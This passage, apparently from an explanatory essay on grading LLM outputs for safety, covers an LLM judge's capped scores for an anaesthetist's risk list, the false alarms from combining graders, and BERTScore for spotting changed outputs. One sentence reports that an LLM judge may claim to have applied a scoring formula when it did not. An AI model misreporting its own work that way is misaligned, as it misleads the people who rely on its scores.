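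The judge gives five scores from 0 to 1. Coverage of the specialist's risks and handling of critical items each count for 30% of the total, correctness and specificity together count for 20%, and the order of priorities and the recommended actions count for 10% each. If the anaesthetist's list omits a critical risk that the evidence supports, the score for critical items can't exceed 0.4, the total can't exceed 69 out of 100, and a person must review the case.

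The limit on the total is essential because a plain weighted average would let good performance on minor points hide a potentially fatal omission. Without the limit, a list that missed one critical risk but was otherwise perfect would get 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.82, or 82 out of 100, which falls in the "medium" band.

Even with the limit, the system can miss the most dangerous errors. Bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable to high levels of oxygen for years, and anaesthetists routinely give extra oxygen. If both the anaesthetist and the specialist overlooked a past bleomycin treatment, their lists would agree and the total could be 100. Clegg and colleagues recognise this problem. They also found that the judge's prompt didn't define how much to deduct for a contradiction, and that an LLM's output may state that a formula was applied when it wasn't. They recommend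 doing the calculations in ordinary software whose steps people can check.

Their paper makes a good case for fixed rules about critical errors, but it reports no error rates, so it can't show that a combination of metrics is more accurate than a single good grader. Combining metrics can also add false alarms. Suppose a developer adds a second check to the invented grader and flags an output if either one flags it. If the second check catches half of the harmful outputs that the first one missed, and independently flags 5% of the harmless ones, the number of harmful outputs caught rises from 180 to 190 out of 200, while total flags rise from 670 to about 1,146. The extra flags may be worthwhile if people read every flagged output and a missed harmful one could kill somebody. But the new raw rate of 11.5% would be even further from the true rate than the old one, so a combined grader needs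 its own validation.

BERTScore isn't among Clegg and colleagues' five measures, and they criticise similarity metrics for failing to detect missing information. The most defensible use of BERTScore in safety testing is probably to find outputs that have changed. After updating a model, a developer can rerun the same prompts and score each new output against an earlier one that a person has approved. A low score means the wording has changed a lot, which is a reason to review the output, but it doesn't show whether the change is for the worse.

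To choose a threshold, the developer can run the old model twice and see how much BERTScore varies when nothing has changed. A high BERTScore should never be enough to approve an output, because a missing "not" hardly lowers the score. The safety grader should still check every new output, and people should read a random sample of those with high BERTScores.
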